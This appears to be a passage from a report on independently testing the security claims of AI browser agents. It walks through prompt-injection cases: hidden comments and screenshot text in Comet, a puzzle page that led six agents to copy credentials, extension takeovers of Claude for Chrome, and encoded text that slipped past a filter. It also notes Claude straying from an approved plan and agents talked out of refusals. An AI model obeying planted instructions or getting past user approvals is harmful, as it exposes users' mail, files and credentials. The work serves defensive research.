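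The user did nothing after that one click. The attacker didn't need to control Reddit, since anyone can post a comment there. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading data on another, but it gives no protection here because the agent moves between the sites with the user's logins, just as the user could.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix two days later. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib later added a note saying that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again.

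The researchers' finding that Perplexity had fixed the flaw did not hold up, just as the vendor's first fix had not held up when retested. The repair may have blocked only the version of the attack described in the report, a problem that also arises when vendors retest their own fixes.

### Text in a screenshot

Two months later Brave found another way to attack the same browser, Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in an image, in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly notice them. Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it along with the user's question to the model, which could then follow the hidden instructions.

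Cleaning up the text of a web page would not stop this attack, because the instructions are in an image. The researchers suspected that Comet used text recognition software but couldn't be sure, since its code isn't public. That uncertainty hardly affects a warning to users, but it matters more for the fix, which only Perplexity could design with full knowledge of the cause.

The same post covers Fellou, a smaller AI browser that showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. Asking the assistant to go to a site sent the site's content to the model, even if the user didn't ask for a summary. Brave could learn this only by varying the user's task as well as the attack. A researcher who tested only summaries would have told people not to summarise unfamiliar pages, advice that wouldn't have protected them.

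Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the screenshot flaw on 1 October, and published both on 21 October 2025. The post's timeline lists no reply or fix from either company. Willison (2025) noticed this the same day and wrote that it wasn't clear whether the vendors had mitigated either bug. Opera asked Brave to hold back another finding, about the Opera Neon browser, and Brave published it later.

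Beyond teaching the model to spot hostile text, Brave recommends that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that summarising a Reddit thread doesn't come with access to the user's email. The security firm Trail of Bits reached a similar diagnosis in January 2026. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that exploited weak isolation in several agentic browsers, with results ranging from false information to data leaking from one site to another. It compares these attacks to kinds of web flaw that browser makers spent years learning to block.

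### Six agents and a puzzle

LayerX, another security firm, tested six products using a web page with a puzzle, themed on the video game *BioShock*, that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that two plus two made five, the next step was to open the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and copy login credentials from it. ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude for Chrome all copied the credentials.

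This was a controlled demonstration with the credentials in a plain text file. The user also had to ask the agent to play a game on an unfamiliar site, which is a less common request than a summary. LayerX doesn't give the number of runs or describe a run in which the agent received the final request without the puzzle. Some of the agents might have copied the file anyway, in which case the game had less effect than the name "BioShocking" suggests.

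The explanation is still plausible because the simulation trick that often won in the competition described earlier works in much the same way. The test-awareness results for GPT-6 Astra raise a similar worry.

LayerX told most of the vendors in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026, but The Hacker News (2026) covered the finding only in June. LayerX lists OpenAI's product as fixed, Anthropic's patch as failed and its own report to Perplexity as "closed / ignored". The other three vendors did not respond. LayerX gives the dates of its reports but no product versions, so a reader in June couldn't tell which version of each agent had failed or whether LayerX had tried the trick on the current version.

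### Claude for Chrome and the other extension

People install browser extensions to block adverts or check spelling. A malicious extension can try to control the agent directly, so an attacker doesn't always need to plant text for the agent to read.

In April 2026 LayerX reported that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, the site of Anthropic's chatbot. The extension checked that a command came from that site but not which script had sent it, and other extensions can run scripts there. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed. Its test extension, which had no special permissions, got Claude to share a private file from Google Drive, send an email, copy private source code, and send a summary of the last five emails to an outsider before deleting the evidence.

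Claude asked for approval before sensitive actions, but the malicious extension could supply the approvals itself, and enough of them eventually got through. The user might never have had the chance to read a request, so this problem goes beyond approval fatigue. Claude consistently refused some other actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders, but LayerX got past these refusals by changing the wording on the page so that Claude misunderstood what a button did.

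Anthropic replied within a day that it already knew of the flaw and had prepared a fix that would remove the component receiving these commands. The next version, 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the component but added new approval requests in front of it. LayerX found that these requests did not protect users who had switched on "Act without asking", and that an attacker could also start a separate session that behaved as if that mode were on. CyberScoop reports more cautiously that the fix made the attack harder, but the researcher could still take over the agent in some scenarios.

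Manifold Security then examined the extension after Anthropic had limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, which stopped attackers from writing their own instructions. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), a click on the page starts a task, and the extension doesn't check whether a person made the click. Manifold faked a click with six lines of code. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the earlier fix limited the available tasks without restricting who could request them.

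The flaw's severity depends on whether "Act without asking" is on. By default, the user must approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. With the setting on, the task runs silently, and the rating rises to 9.6. Constantin wrote that any extension a user installs could do this, though the extension must be able to run code on claude.ai. LayerX had found that condition easy to meet.

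The demonstration, as The Hacker News describes it, shows an outsider starting a task that reads private mail, but not receiving the mail. The fixed tasks probably make the mail harder to obtain, because the outsider can't add an instruction to send the contents anywhere.

Manifold got the same result whether the extension was running Opus, Sonnet or Fable, so the fault is in the extension rather than the model. Measuring attack success rates for these models would not have revealed it, and neither would planting hostile emails, because the agent followed only instructions that Anthropic had written.

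Manifold also reported a weakness that nobody can currently exploit from outside. The agent's side panel starts without permission checks if its internal address contains a certain setting. Anthropic closed the report as informative, saying that only the extension adds that setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That fairly describes the current risk, but LayerX had described starting a similar session from outside in version 1.0.70, so Manifold had reason to want the setting removed before another bug exposed it.

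Manifold sent both reports on 21 May. Anthropic closed the fake-click report too, because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". On 7 July Manifold checked version 1.0.80, eight releases later, and found the relevant code unchanged.

Both firms' work counts as black-box testing even though Manifold read the extension's code, because every customer who installs the extension receives a copy. That access also made the finding unusually easy to check. The Hacker News downloaded version 1.0.80, went through all 90 code files and found both weaknesses. It found no public advisory from Anthropic, and no patch was available as of 14 July 2026.

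| Finding | Reported | Vendor's response | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, hidden comment | 25 July 2025 | First fix on 27 July, incomplete. Later fix also incomplete | 20 August 2025 |
| Fellou, visible page text | 20 August 2025 | None listed | 21 October 2025 |
| Comet, text in screenshots | 1 October 2025 | None listed | 21 October 2025 |
| BioShocking, six agents | October 2025 to January 2026 | One fix, one failed patch, one report closed or ignored, three without a reply | June 2026 |
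| Claude for Chrome, ClaudeBleed | 27 April 2026 | Partial fix on 6 May | After the partial fix |
| Claude for Chrome, fake click | 21 May 2026 | Report closed, code unchanged on 7 July | July 2026 |

### A test of one component

Researchers sometimes test one part of a product because they have access to it. Perplexity published BrowseSafe, a model that scans web pages for prompt injection before the agent reads them. Perplexity also uses the model in Comet. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, the company claimed that BrowseSafe detects 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.

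The security firm Lasso downloaded BrowseSafe and attacked it over a weekend in December 2025. *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025) describes how the firm disguised each of a set of malicious requests in several ways and placed them inside web page code, because Perplexity had designed the filter for web pages. BrowseSafe marked 36% of the attempts as safe. It was weakest against text in unusual encodings, an old and well-known kind of disguise.

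Lasso's 64% detection rate doesn't necessarily contradict Perplexity's 91%, because the two tests used different attacks. The 36% that Lasso got past the filter is an average over the disguises its program happened to include, and would have been higher with more of the successful ones. The more useful result is that the filter was weak against encoded text, which Perplexity could fix by training it on such text.

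Dror and colleagues labelled every attack that got past the filter as "hacked", although they had left out the browser and the agent to test the filter alone. In a complete product, the agent would still have to decode the disguised text and obey it, and other safeguards might then block the action. If a filter missed 36% of attacks and the agent obeyed one in ten of those, 3.6% of attacks would succeed. Lasso's test does not provide enough information to calculate the real figure for Comet.

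To judge how well BrowseSafe works, a researcher would also have to run many harmless pages through it, including ones that mention prompt injection or contain encoded text for legitimate reasons.

Dror and colleagues have a stronger case against how Perplexity promoted the filter. The company told developers they could immediately protect their agents without building their own safeguards. A developer who believed this might have installed only BrowseSafe, and the attacks that Lasso got past it would then have reached the agent.

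### The fuzzing study

A person can try a few dozen attacks in an afternoon. Fuzzing, an older method from software testing, uses a program to generate many more inputs and watch for failures. Cohen built a fuzzer that runs inside the browser and tests browser agents. It can start from any of 248 attack templates. It opens each attack page in a new tab, gets the agent to read it and waits up to 30 seconds to see whether the agent clicks a link it has no reason to click. If the agent does, the program records the attack as successful. A language model then uses the results of the last five attempts to write the next attack.

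Scoring by a click doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's answer. The program also records network requests and changes to the page, so a researcher can later see what led up to the click. Each round took between 10 and 13 seconds on average, so one person with a good computer could run a hundred in about 20 minutes. But the method misses attacks that don't involve a click, as Cohen acknowledges. For example, an agent could leak private data in a summary and still pass.

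Cohen's headline result is much less reliable than his method. He writes in the abstract that all the browsers and extensions tested blocked simple attacks, but that by the tenth round even the best failed in 58 to 74% of cases. In the body of the paper, the same percentages appear in a table of "projected success rates" from an "illustrative" model. The products have labels such as "Native AI Browser A" instead of names. Cohen writes that his test agent was "an in-house simulation" and that the results don't reflect the security of any particular product.

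The projection doesn't fit its own formula either. Cohen gives the chance that an attack gets through in round i as:

P(i) = 1 − e^(−0.23 × i)

This works out at 50% in the third round and 90% in the tenth, but the table lists 0 to 8% for the third and 58 to 74% for the tenth. For the in-house agent, 5 to 15% of attacks succeeded, depending on which model wrote them. Cohen calls even these figures example data.

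The 58 to 74% range is therefore not a measured failure rate for real browsers. The study of twelve defences is much better evidence that adaptive attacks can beat an agent that blocks fixed ones. Researchers could use Cohen's public program to find out how quickly this happens with a real product. They would need to name the product and version and repeat the test many times on each one, since a single series of a hundred attacks may succeed early by chance or not at all.

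### A map without an exploit

Researchers can also learn about a product without breaking it. After Anthropic opened Claude for Chrome to all paying subscribers in December 2025, Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, published a list of what the agent could read and do in *Claude in Chrome*. The group called this an initial assessment and did not include a working attack.

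The agent is logged in to every site where the user is logged in, and the user can't turn this off. Atlas, by contrast, had a logged-out mode. The agent reads pages as a structured list of buttons and fields, as plain text and as a screenshot. It can also see the requests a page sends, read messages in the browser's console and run code on the open page. Running an attacker's code on somebody else's site is one of the oldest and most serious kinds of web attack, so an agent that can run code on request is an obvious target.

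Other researchers can use a map like this to decide where to plant hostile content and which actions to watch for, but it can't show that an attack would work. Some of the dangers on it may also be smaller than they look. For example, Zenity warns that the list of requests could expose login tokens, but also notes that the tool leaves out the headers and contents of each request. Websites often send tokens in those parts, so the agent would see only the ones that appear in a web address.

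Zenity did observe one failure, which didn't involve an attacker. In the "Ask before acting" mode, Claude shows the user a plan, including the sites it expects to visit, and waits for approval. Zenity asked it to summarise a page and approved a simple plan, but Claude also visited Wikipedia, which wasn't in the plan. The visit was harmless, but it suggests that the approved plan describes what the agent intends to do without strictly limiting what it can do. With only one example, it's hard to know whether Claude often departs from its plans or whether the software would have stopped a more serious departure.

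A researcher could easily turn this observation into a test by approving a plan that names one site, planting a reason to visit another, and counting how often the agent visits the second site without asking again. Repeating the test with a site that holds private data, such as a bank's, would show whether the permission system treats it differently from Wikipedia.

### Agents that run on the vendor's computers

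These methods work best on browsers and extensions, which run on the researcher's own computer. Agents like Muse and dots do much of their work on virtual computers in the cloud. A researcher can't download that software and compare two versions, as Manifold did, and the vendor can change it without showing a new version number. The date and time of each run are then the only record of which version the researcher tested.

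Researchers can still check the sent folder and the logs of their own web pages. But if an attack on Muse fails, they can't tell whether the model ignored the hostile text or whether Sentinel, the second agent that checks its online actions, stopped the attack.

Memory makes the tests slower, so one that takes Cohen's program a few seconds in a browser could take days. To find out whether a hostile email can plant a false note that the agent acts on later, the researcher has to wait, give the agent an unrelated task and see what it does. Because dots launched without a way to view individual memories, the researcher would have to infer from the agent's behaviour whether it had saved the note, and then reset the agent before the next run.

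### What the researchers sell

Almost everyone who publishes these findings has something to gain from them. Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet, and its post about Comet's flaw also promotes the safer agent that Brave was planning. LayerX sells a browser extension that protects companies using AI browsers. According to TechIntelPro, the extension supports Atlas, Comet and Genspark, three of the six products that failed LayerX's puzzle. Lasso advises BrowseSafe users to red-team their agents before release and monitor them afterwards, and it sells both services.

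A demonstration can be accurate even when the company behind it has a commercial interest. Perplexity, for example, could check whether the agent posted the login code on Reddit before it replied to the researchers. The interest is more likely to affect which products a company tests and how it describes the danger. LayerX writes that it can get an AI browser to carry out any command once the agent treats its situation as no longer real, but it demonstrated only the copying of one file. Catchy names such as BioShocking and ClaudeBleed help a finding reach customers as well as engineers.

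Vendors have an interest in playing down flaws. Anthropic could close a report as a duplicate for good technical reasons, or because an open report looks bad, and outsiders can't tell which. The most useful check is for someone who sells neither the agent nor protection for it to repeat the work. The Hacker News did this for part of Manifold's work by reading the code, though a news site also benefits from a dramatic story.

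Researchers seldom publish attacks that failed, and repeating tests can't correct this bias. A company that attacks an agent for two weeks without success has nothing to publicize and may move on to a weaker product. Brave reported that Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions, but this is a rare exception, and it was included only because another attack worked. Counting published flaws is therefore a poor way to compare agents. Claude for Chrome may appear so often in these reports because it is less secure than its rivals, or because it is popular and anyone can read its code.

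## Which launch claims an outsider can check

Launch announcements include some claims that a customer could disprove in an afternoon and others that nobody outside the company can test. The table lists six common claims, what black-box testing can show about each, and the evidence that would confirm or refute it.

| Claim | Can black-box testing confirm it? | Can black-box testing refute it? | Evidence needed |
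|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent always asks before buying" | No | Yes, with one reproducible purchase | Permission settings, a recording of the run and the shop's order record |
| "Attacks succeed 0.5% of the time" | Not without the vendor's attacks | Not without the vendor's attacks | The attacks or a fair sample of them, the build, the settings and the scoring rule |
| "We tested extensively" | No | No | Who tested what, for how long, and what they found |
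| "This flaw is fixed" | Only for the reported attack | Yes, if the attack or a close variant still works | The original attack, how often it used to work, and version numbers from before and after |
| "We have seen no attacks in the wild" | No | Rarely | The vendor's incident reports and a description of what its monitoring can detect |
| "Your data is not kept" | No | Sometimes, if deleted data reappears | An inspection of the vendor's servers, logs and backups |

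### One unapproved purchase

An outsider can refute the claim that an agent always asks before buying by finding one purchase it made without asking. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had given it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, and it bought the eggs without asking him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the cost as $31.43 and notes that OpenAI had promised a confirmation before purchases. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", according to The Washington Post.

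OpenAI's admission settled the matter. Without it, one person's account of one purchase would have been open to doubt, because users sometimes forget permissions they have granted, as the YouTuber who tested Muse did. A researcher who can't count on an admission should record the session and settings, keep the shop's order record, and reproduce the purchase on a fresh account.

No number of successful tests can prove that an agent always asks before making a purchase. If it asks before each of 300 test purchases, the rule of three puts the rate at which it fails to ask at up to about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, it would make 10,000 unapproved purchases in a million.

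Whether a counterexample disproves a claim depends on the claim's wording. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a safeguard "designed to require explicit confirmation before high-impact actions". This is a claim about the design, so even repeated failures would not disprove it. Anthropic promises confirmations only for certain high-risk actions. The newer version of its Chrome side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", a setting in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only for those it judges to need approval. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has the heading "You're always in control", which is too vague to test.

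Other promises are specific enough to test. AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's agent asks before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus* reports that dots need the user's confirmation for important actions, including purchases. A researcher could test either promise by setting up a small shop and asking the agent to "find", "get" or "sort out" a cheap product. Varying the wording would be useful because Fowler had asked Operator only to find something.

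Outsiders can refute other sweeping promises in the same way. In one test by the security firm Guardio, Perplexity's Comet filled in a user's credentials on a fake bank page (iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*). That test would have refuted a claim by Perplexity that Comet never enters passwords on fake sites.

### Checking a fix

Researchers can refute a claimed fix by successfully repeating the attack, as Brave did with Comet and LayerX did with Claude for Chrome. Confirming a fix is harder, and the number of tries needed depends on how often the attack used to work. If it worked half the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance only 3% of the time, so they are good evidence that something has changed. If it worked 5% of the time, the researcher needs 59 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

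If an attack that used to work fails in 59 of 59 tries on a named version of the product, the researcher has learned only that this attack works less often than before. A reworded attack may still succeed, so it is more accurate to report the test result and the version than to say the flaw is gone.

### Claims about what happens inside the company

An outsider can't disprove "we tested extensively" by testing the product, because the vendor hasn't said how much testing it did. The vendor may have tested for months and still missed a serious flaw that someone finds an hour after launch. Even if the vendor publishes the details listed earlier, an outsider can mostly check only whether they are consistent with each other.

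A vendor that says "We have seen no attacks in the wild" is reporting only what it has noticed. A vendor with poor monitoring could say this honestly even while attackers were stealing its customers' emails. Outsiders can search public pages for hostile text, and SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes a Google study that did this with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google found injections ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data, and reported that malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But the study doesn't show whether any agent followed them, and a web archive doesn't contain private emails.

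Outsiders can sometimes disprove a data-retention claim, but they can't confirm one. They can give the agent an invented code word, delete the conversation and see whether the word turns up in a later session. If it does, the vendor or the agent kept it somewhere. If it doesn't, a copy may still sit in a log that the agent never reads. Safeguards can create such copies. Anthropic says that its automatic check on Claude's actions in Chrome can access the latest screenshot, and that the company can keep a copy in its record of the check. A customer could not have discovered this by using the extension.

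### Two hundred tries against a claimed 0.5%

Suppose a vendor announces that email attacks on its agent succeed 0.5% of the time. A researcher sends 200 attack emails to test mailboxes, resets the agent after each one and counts the successes. If the claim holds for these attacks and the tries are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is:

P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.005ᵏ × 0.995²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 tries succeed. The researcher should expect one success on average, and can add up the probabilities to see how unlikely a higher count would be.

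| Successes in 200 tries | Chance of at least this many if the rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |

Two successes could easily happen by chance, even though the measured rate would be double the claimed one. Four would be hard to explain by chance, because the measured rate would be 2%, with a 95% range from just above the claimed 0.5% to about 5%.

If none of the 200 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5%, three times the vendor's figure, so the researcher has not confirmed the claim. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take about 600 attacks with no successes, and reaching Anthropic's figure of "less than 0.08%" would take about 3,750.

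Those numbers of runs are large but feasible. Saban (2026) estimates in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* that each run of a browser test on a leading model took 30 to 60 seconds and cost $0.10 to $0.50 through the developer API. At that rate, 600 runs would take at most 10 hours and cost at most $300, while 3,750 would take at most 63 hours and cost at most about $1,900. Testing the consumer product would be slower because subscriptions have usage limits and someone has to restore the mailbox after each run.

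A test of 200 tries can also miss a large discrepancy. If the true rate were 2%, four times the claimed rate, the researcher would see fewer than four successes 43% of the time.

Selective publication can instead make the risk look higher than it is. Suppose the vendor's claim is correct and ten teams each make 200 tries. There is a 17% chance that at least one team sees four or more successful attacks. If only that team publishes, readers will think the vendor understated the risk. Researchers can guard against this by announcing the attacks and the number of tries in advance, and by publishing whatever they find.

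### When both numbers are right

Even a result that luck can't explain may not contradict the vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor tested ten kinds of attack in equal numbers. One kind succeeded 5% of the time and the other nine never did, so the overall rate was 0.5%. A researcher who tests only the kind that worked should expect ten successes in 200 tries. That many would almost never occur by chance if the true rate were 0.5%, but the vendor still reported its own test correctly.

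Saban's data contain a more extreme case. In a test of coding agents, he planted hostile instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular job. He made 120 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 using three methods. One method succeeded in all 40 of its attempts. There were only 40 successes in total, so the other two must have failed in all 80 of theirs. Depending on the choice of methods, an honest tester could have reported an attack success rate of 0%, 33% or 100%.

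A researcher would need to run the vendor's own attacks, or a random sample of them, on the same build with the same settings and scoring rule to contradict a published rate. Vendors rarely release any of this, so rates are among the hardest launch claims to refute, even though they look the most precise.

The researcher's result is still useful to customers. If an agent falls for 2% of a plausible set of attacks, customers face that risk even if the vendor's 0.5% was accurate, because attackers aren't limited to the vendor's test set. The researcher should report the 2% as a finding about the attacks they tested, without suggesting that the vendor lied.

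### What counts as a successful attack

The researcher and the vendor also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard in its benchmark for automated red-teaming services, programs that generate attacks on an agent and deliver them. The benchmark has 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a trading agent. After each run, a separate program inspects the application's records and data, so the results don't rely on the services' judgements of their own attacks.

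A secret counts as leaked only if it turns up where an unauthorised person can read it, even if the agent says it has leaked it. In one shop scenario, a seller's product review tries to make the agent email a customer's orders to the seller, and the checking program searches outgoing mail for that customer's data. To check for unauthorised refunds, the program looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't allow any. In a banking scenario, it records the existing transactions after the attacker has planted the hostile content, so that the attacker's preparations aren't counted as the agent's actions.

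Zhou and colleagues record crashes and timeouts separately from failed attacks, because an agent that never received an attack hasn't resisted it. When an attack reaches the agent and fails, they conclude only that the service did not demonstrate that violation under the tested conditions.

So far they have published two runs, both using the Promptfoo service. In the first, Promptfoo sent ten messages trying to get Letta Code, a coding agent, to post a secret key in a discussion thread. The agent never posted the key, but its first reply included part of a hash of the key. The checking program looked for the key itself and recorded no leak. A partial hash of a long random key is probably useless to an attacker, but two honest testers could score the same reply differently.

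In the second run, the attacker tried to get confidential figures about a merger from Clawith, an office application with several agents. The agent refused three times. In the fourth round it accepted the attacker's unsupported claim that a project lead had approved the request, and in the fifth it fetched the figures and posted them to the group. A tester who stopped after three refusals would have recorded the agent as safe. One run can't show how often this would happen.

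Outsiders can apply only part of this method to a commercial product. They can prove that an email arrived or an order went through, because those effects appear in accounts they control, but they can't inspect the vendor's records to see whether the agent saved a false note for later. The applications in the benchmark also run locally, with simulated versions of some outside services, so they may lack restrictions that a commercial product would have.

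### An audit of published attack rates

Outside researchers' figures can be as hard to check as vendors'. Saban, who works at the AI evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, audited six research papers on attacks against browser and computer agents, whose headline success rates were as high as 98%. For each paper, he recorded whether the model tested was still available and whether the researchers had released their attack text. For five of the six, he also tried attacks of the same kind on newer models.

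He counts four papers that tested a retired model and didn't release their attack text, which would mean their results could never be fully reproduced. His own table clearly supports this for only one paper. Three others tested several models, some of which were still available. His finding about attack text is better supported. By his account, five of the six papers released none of their optimised attacks, and the sixth released only some.

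Saban's experiments consisted of 793 runs on mock websites, such as a bank, a shop and a staff portal. He wrote 56 attacks by hand, partly from descriptions in earlier papers. But 564 of the runs were simple one-step tests on two older models. About 6.5% of attacks succeeded in those tests, mostly by telling the agent its task was already complete. Only 158 runs used the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

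The headline result for those two is no successful attacks in 140 runs, with an upper bound of 2.6%. Four of the 140 appear to have contained no attack, which barely changes the bound. A more serious problem is that Saban excluded 18 runs of a bank-balance task, which contained the only two successful attacks, because the balance on the page no longer matched his answer key. The mismatch affected whether the agent got credit for the task, but not whether it obeyed a banner telling it to stop, as it did in both successful attacks. Including the 18 runs gives 2 successful attacks in 158 runs, or 1.3%, with an upper bound of 4.5%. Saban discloses both versions, so readers can make the correction themselves.

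Both rates are far below those in the older papers, but they don't refute the earlier results, because both the models and the wording of the attacks had changed. Saban thinks the wording matters most, since the most successful earlier attacks came from programs that optimised the text. He tested this with a limited automated attacker, which failed in all 100 runs. It had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack, so the failure is weak evidence about stronger programs. The newer models may simply be better at resisting such attacks.

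Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly every attack in the browser, but skill-file attacks beat it in 40 of 40 attempts. The best method against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. A developer who claims at launch that a model "resists prompt injection" therefore needs to specify where the hostile text was.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

A researcher needs days to make several hundred tries, and a vendor can change a cloud agent during that time without telling anyone. If the first 300 tries ran on one version and the rest on another, the combined success rate describes neither version. Researchers can guard against this by repeating a harmless control attack throughout the test. If the control used to work half the time, the chance of it failing ten times in a row is about 0.1% if the agent hasn't changed, so after such a run the researcher should start a new count.

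Customers may also have different versions on the same day. According to Anthropic, its Chrome side panel already ran as a Cowork session on some plans, with automatic approval as the default, but Pro subscribers did not have the change yet. A finding about "Claude in Chrome" could therefore apply to only some customers, so researchers need to report the plan as well as the version.

Staged access delays independent testing. Sada Elbalad's *اترك المهام للذكاء الاصطناعي.. كيف تستخدم وكلاء Dots من OpenAI؟* reports that individuals needed a Pro subscription, costing at least $100 a month, to use dots at launch, and that even users with eligible accounts could wait several days for access. By the wider release in December, OpenAI had reworked the confirmation system (InfoCity, *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus*, 2026). Many researchers could therefore test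 the confirmations only after OpenAI had changed them, and a failure found in September may no longer occur.

Random variation can look like a fix. One of Saban's attacks worked on Sonnet 4.6 but failed when he ran it again. He attributes this to randomness in the model, but he had also repaired a bug in his test software between the two runs, and either could explain the failure. Repeating the attack many times on both versions of the test software would have distinguished between them.

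Claims about causes are even harder to check than claims about outcomes because the agent's reasoning is hidden. Saban argues that the models' resistance comes from their training, since they still resisted when he removed the safety instructions and even when he told the agent to follow any notice on the page. He could vary those instructions because he used the developers' interface, but a subscriber can't change them. He also had only 24 runs of Sonnet 4.6 for four sets of instructions. If he divided them equally, each set had six runs, and six failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%.

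### What would make more claims checkable

The easiest improvement would be to show a build identifier in every session and change it whenever the vendor alters the model, the safeguards or the default settings. Researchers could then sort their runs by version, and customers could check whether a published finding applied to the version they were using. The identifier would help attackers very little, since they can already test whether an attack works. However, it wouldn't show what had changed or give researchers access to old versions.

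A frozen test build would let outside researchers repeat a finding after customers had moved to a newer version. The vendor would keep the launch version running for researchers for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. Developers can already request a dated version of a model, but only until the vendor retires it. Saban had to abandon a planned comparison when Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because a frozen agent would keep its known flaws, it should have access only to invented accounts.

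Research accounts would deal with staged access and usage limits. They could also show whether a classifier, a site block or the model stopped an attack, without revealing the full reasoning. The vendor would know which accounts belonged to researchers and could protect them more strictly than ordinary ones, deliberately or by accident, so researchers should repeat some tests on ordinary subscriptions. Vendors would also have to screen applicants, because knowing which safeguard stopped an attack would help a real attacker too.

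Better records of each run would help most with checking claims about permission. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme in which the agent's provider digitally signs a record of what the user has authorised, and the retailer checks each purchase against it before taking payment. In the egg case, a rule that allowed searching but not buying would have stopped the order at checkout, even though Operator was logged in. Stuff (2026) adds that each company involved would keep records that reveal later tampering, and the user would get a plain-language receipt.

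Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already provides some of this. According to Stuff, AP2 creates records that can show the limits a user approved and what information each party received. But the protocol doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them, and a customer who discovers a purchase months later needs both. A signed approval also wouldn't prove that the user had read the request. These records would cover purchases much better than they would cover deleted emails, because a purchase involves a retailer with its own reasons to check.

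The best way to check attack success rates is to have an independent auditor run the held-out test described earlier. The auditor could settle the dispute in the worked example by running both the vendor's and the researcher's attacks on the same build. If the vendor's attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time and the researcher's 2%, both figures would be correct, and customers would learn which kinds of attack the vendor had left out. The auditor would need at least 600 runs to support the 0.5% figure, and far more to support the rates vendors now advertise.

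Checking a claim that data is not kept would require an auditor with access to the servers, or a system that never gives the vendor the data in readable form. OpenAI has previewed a system close to the second kind, called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks review the content, the customer controls the encrypted storage, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. An independent party would still have to verify that the system works as described. OpenAI designed it for business customers and developers, so it would not cover a subscriber who connects a personal mailbox to a dot.

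## Permission to test, reporting and repair

Independent researchers need an account to test a released agent, and the vendor can close that account. Testing may break the vendor's terms even when the researcher owns every mailbox involved. Vendors' policies on such testing differ, and they also affect whether researchers report their findings and whether anyone pays for them.

### What a researcher risks

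The most likely penalty is a suspended account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did this most often. It gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator copied existing images. Suspended users got no refund, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Someone testing an agent would also lose its saved memories and connected accounts, which can take days to set up again.

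This evidence is anecdotal. Longpre et al. relied on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues, and withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. They also note that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so the deterrent effect could be larger than it looks.

Lawsuits are a less likely but more serious risk. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a company can sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits over bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues think AI developers could use either law against researchers, though they acknowledge that applying the CFAA to attacks on AI models is complicated. They also note that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright,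 OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Some violations of both laws are crimes, and a vendor's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice announced a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw it.

Testing an agent can also involve companies that never agreed to the test. Brave's attack on Comet used a Reddit comment and a Gmail inbox, and a promise from Perplexity would not have bound Reddit or Google. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside services, OpenAI's bounty rules require testers to comply with those services' terms. A researcher can avoid the problem by running a private mail server and an invented shop, but then the test doesn't cover the services customers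 use.

### What safe harbour covers

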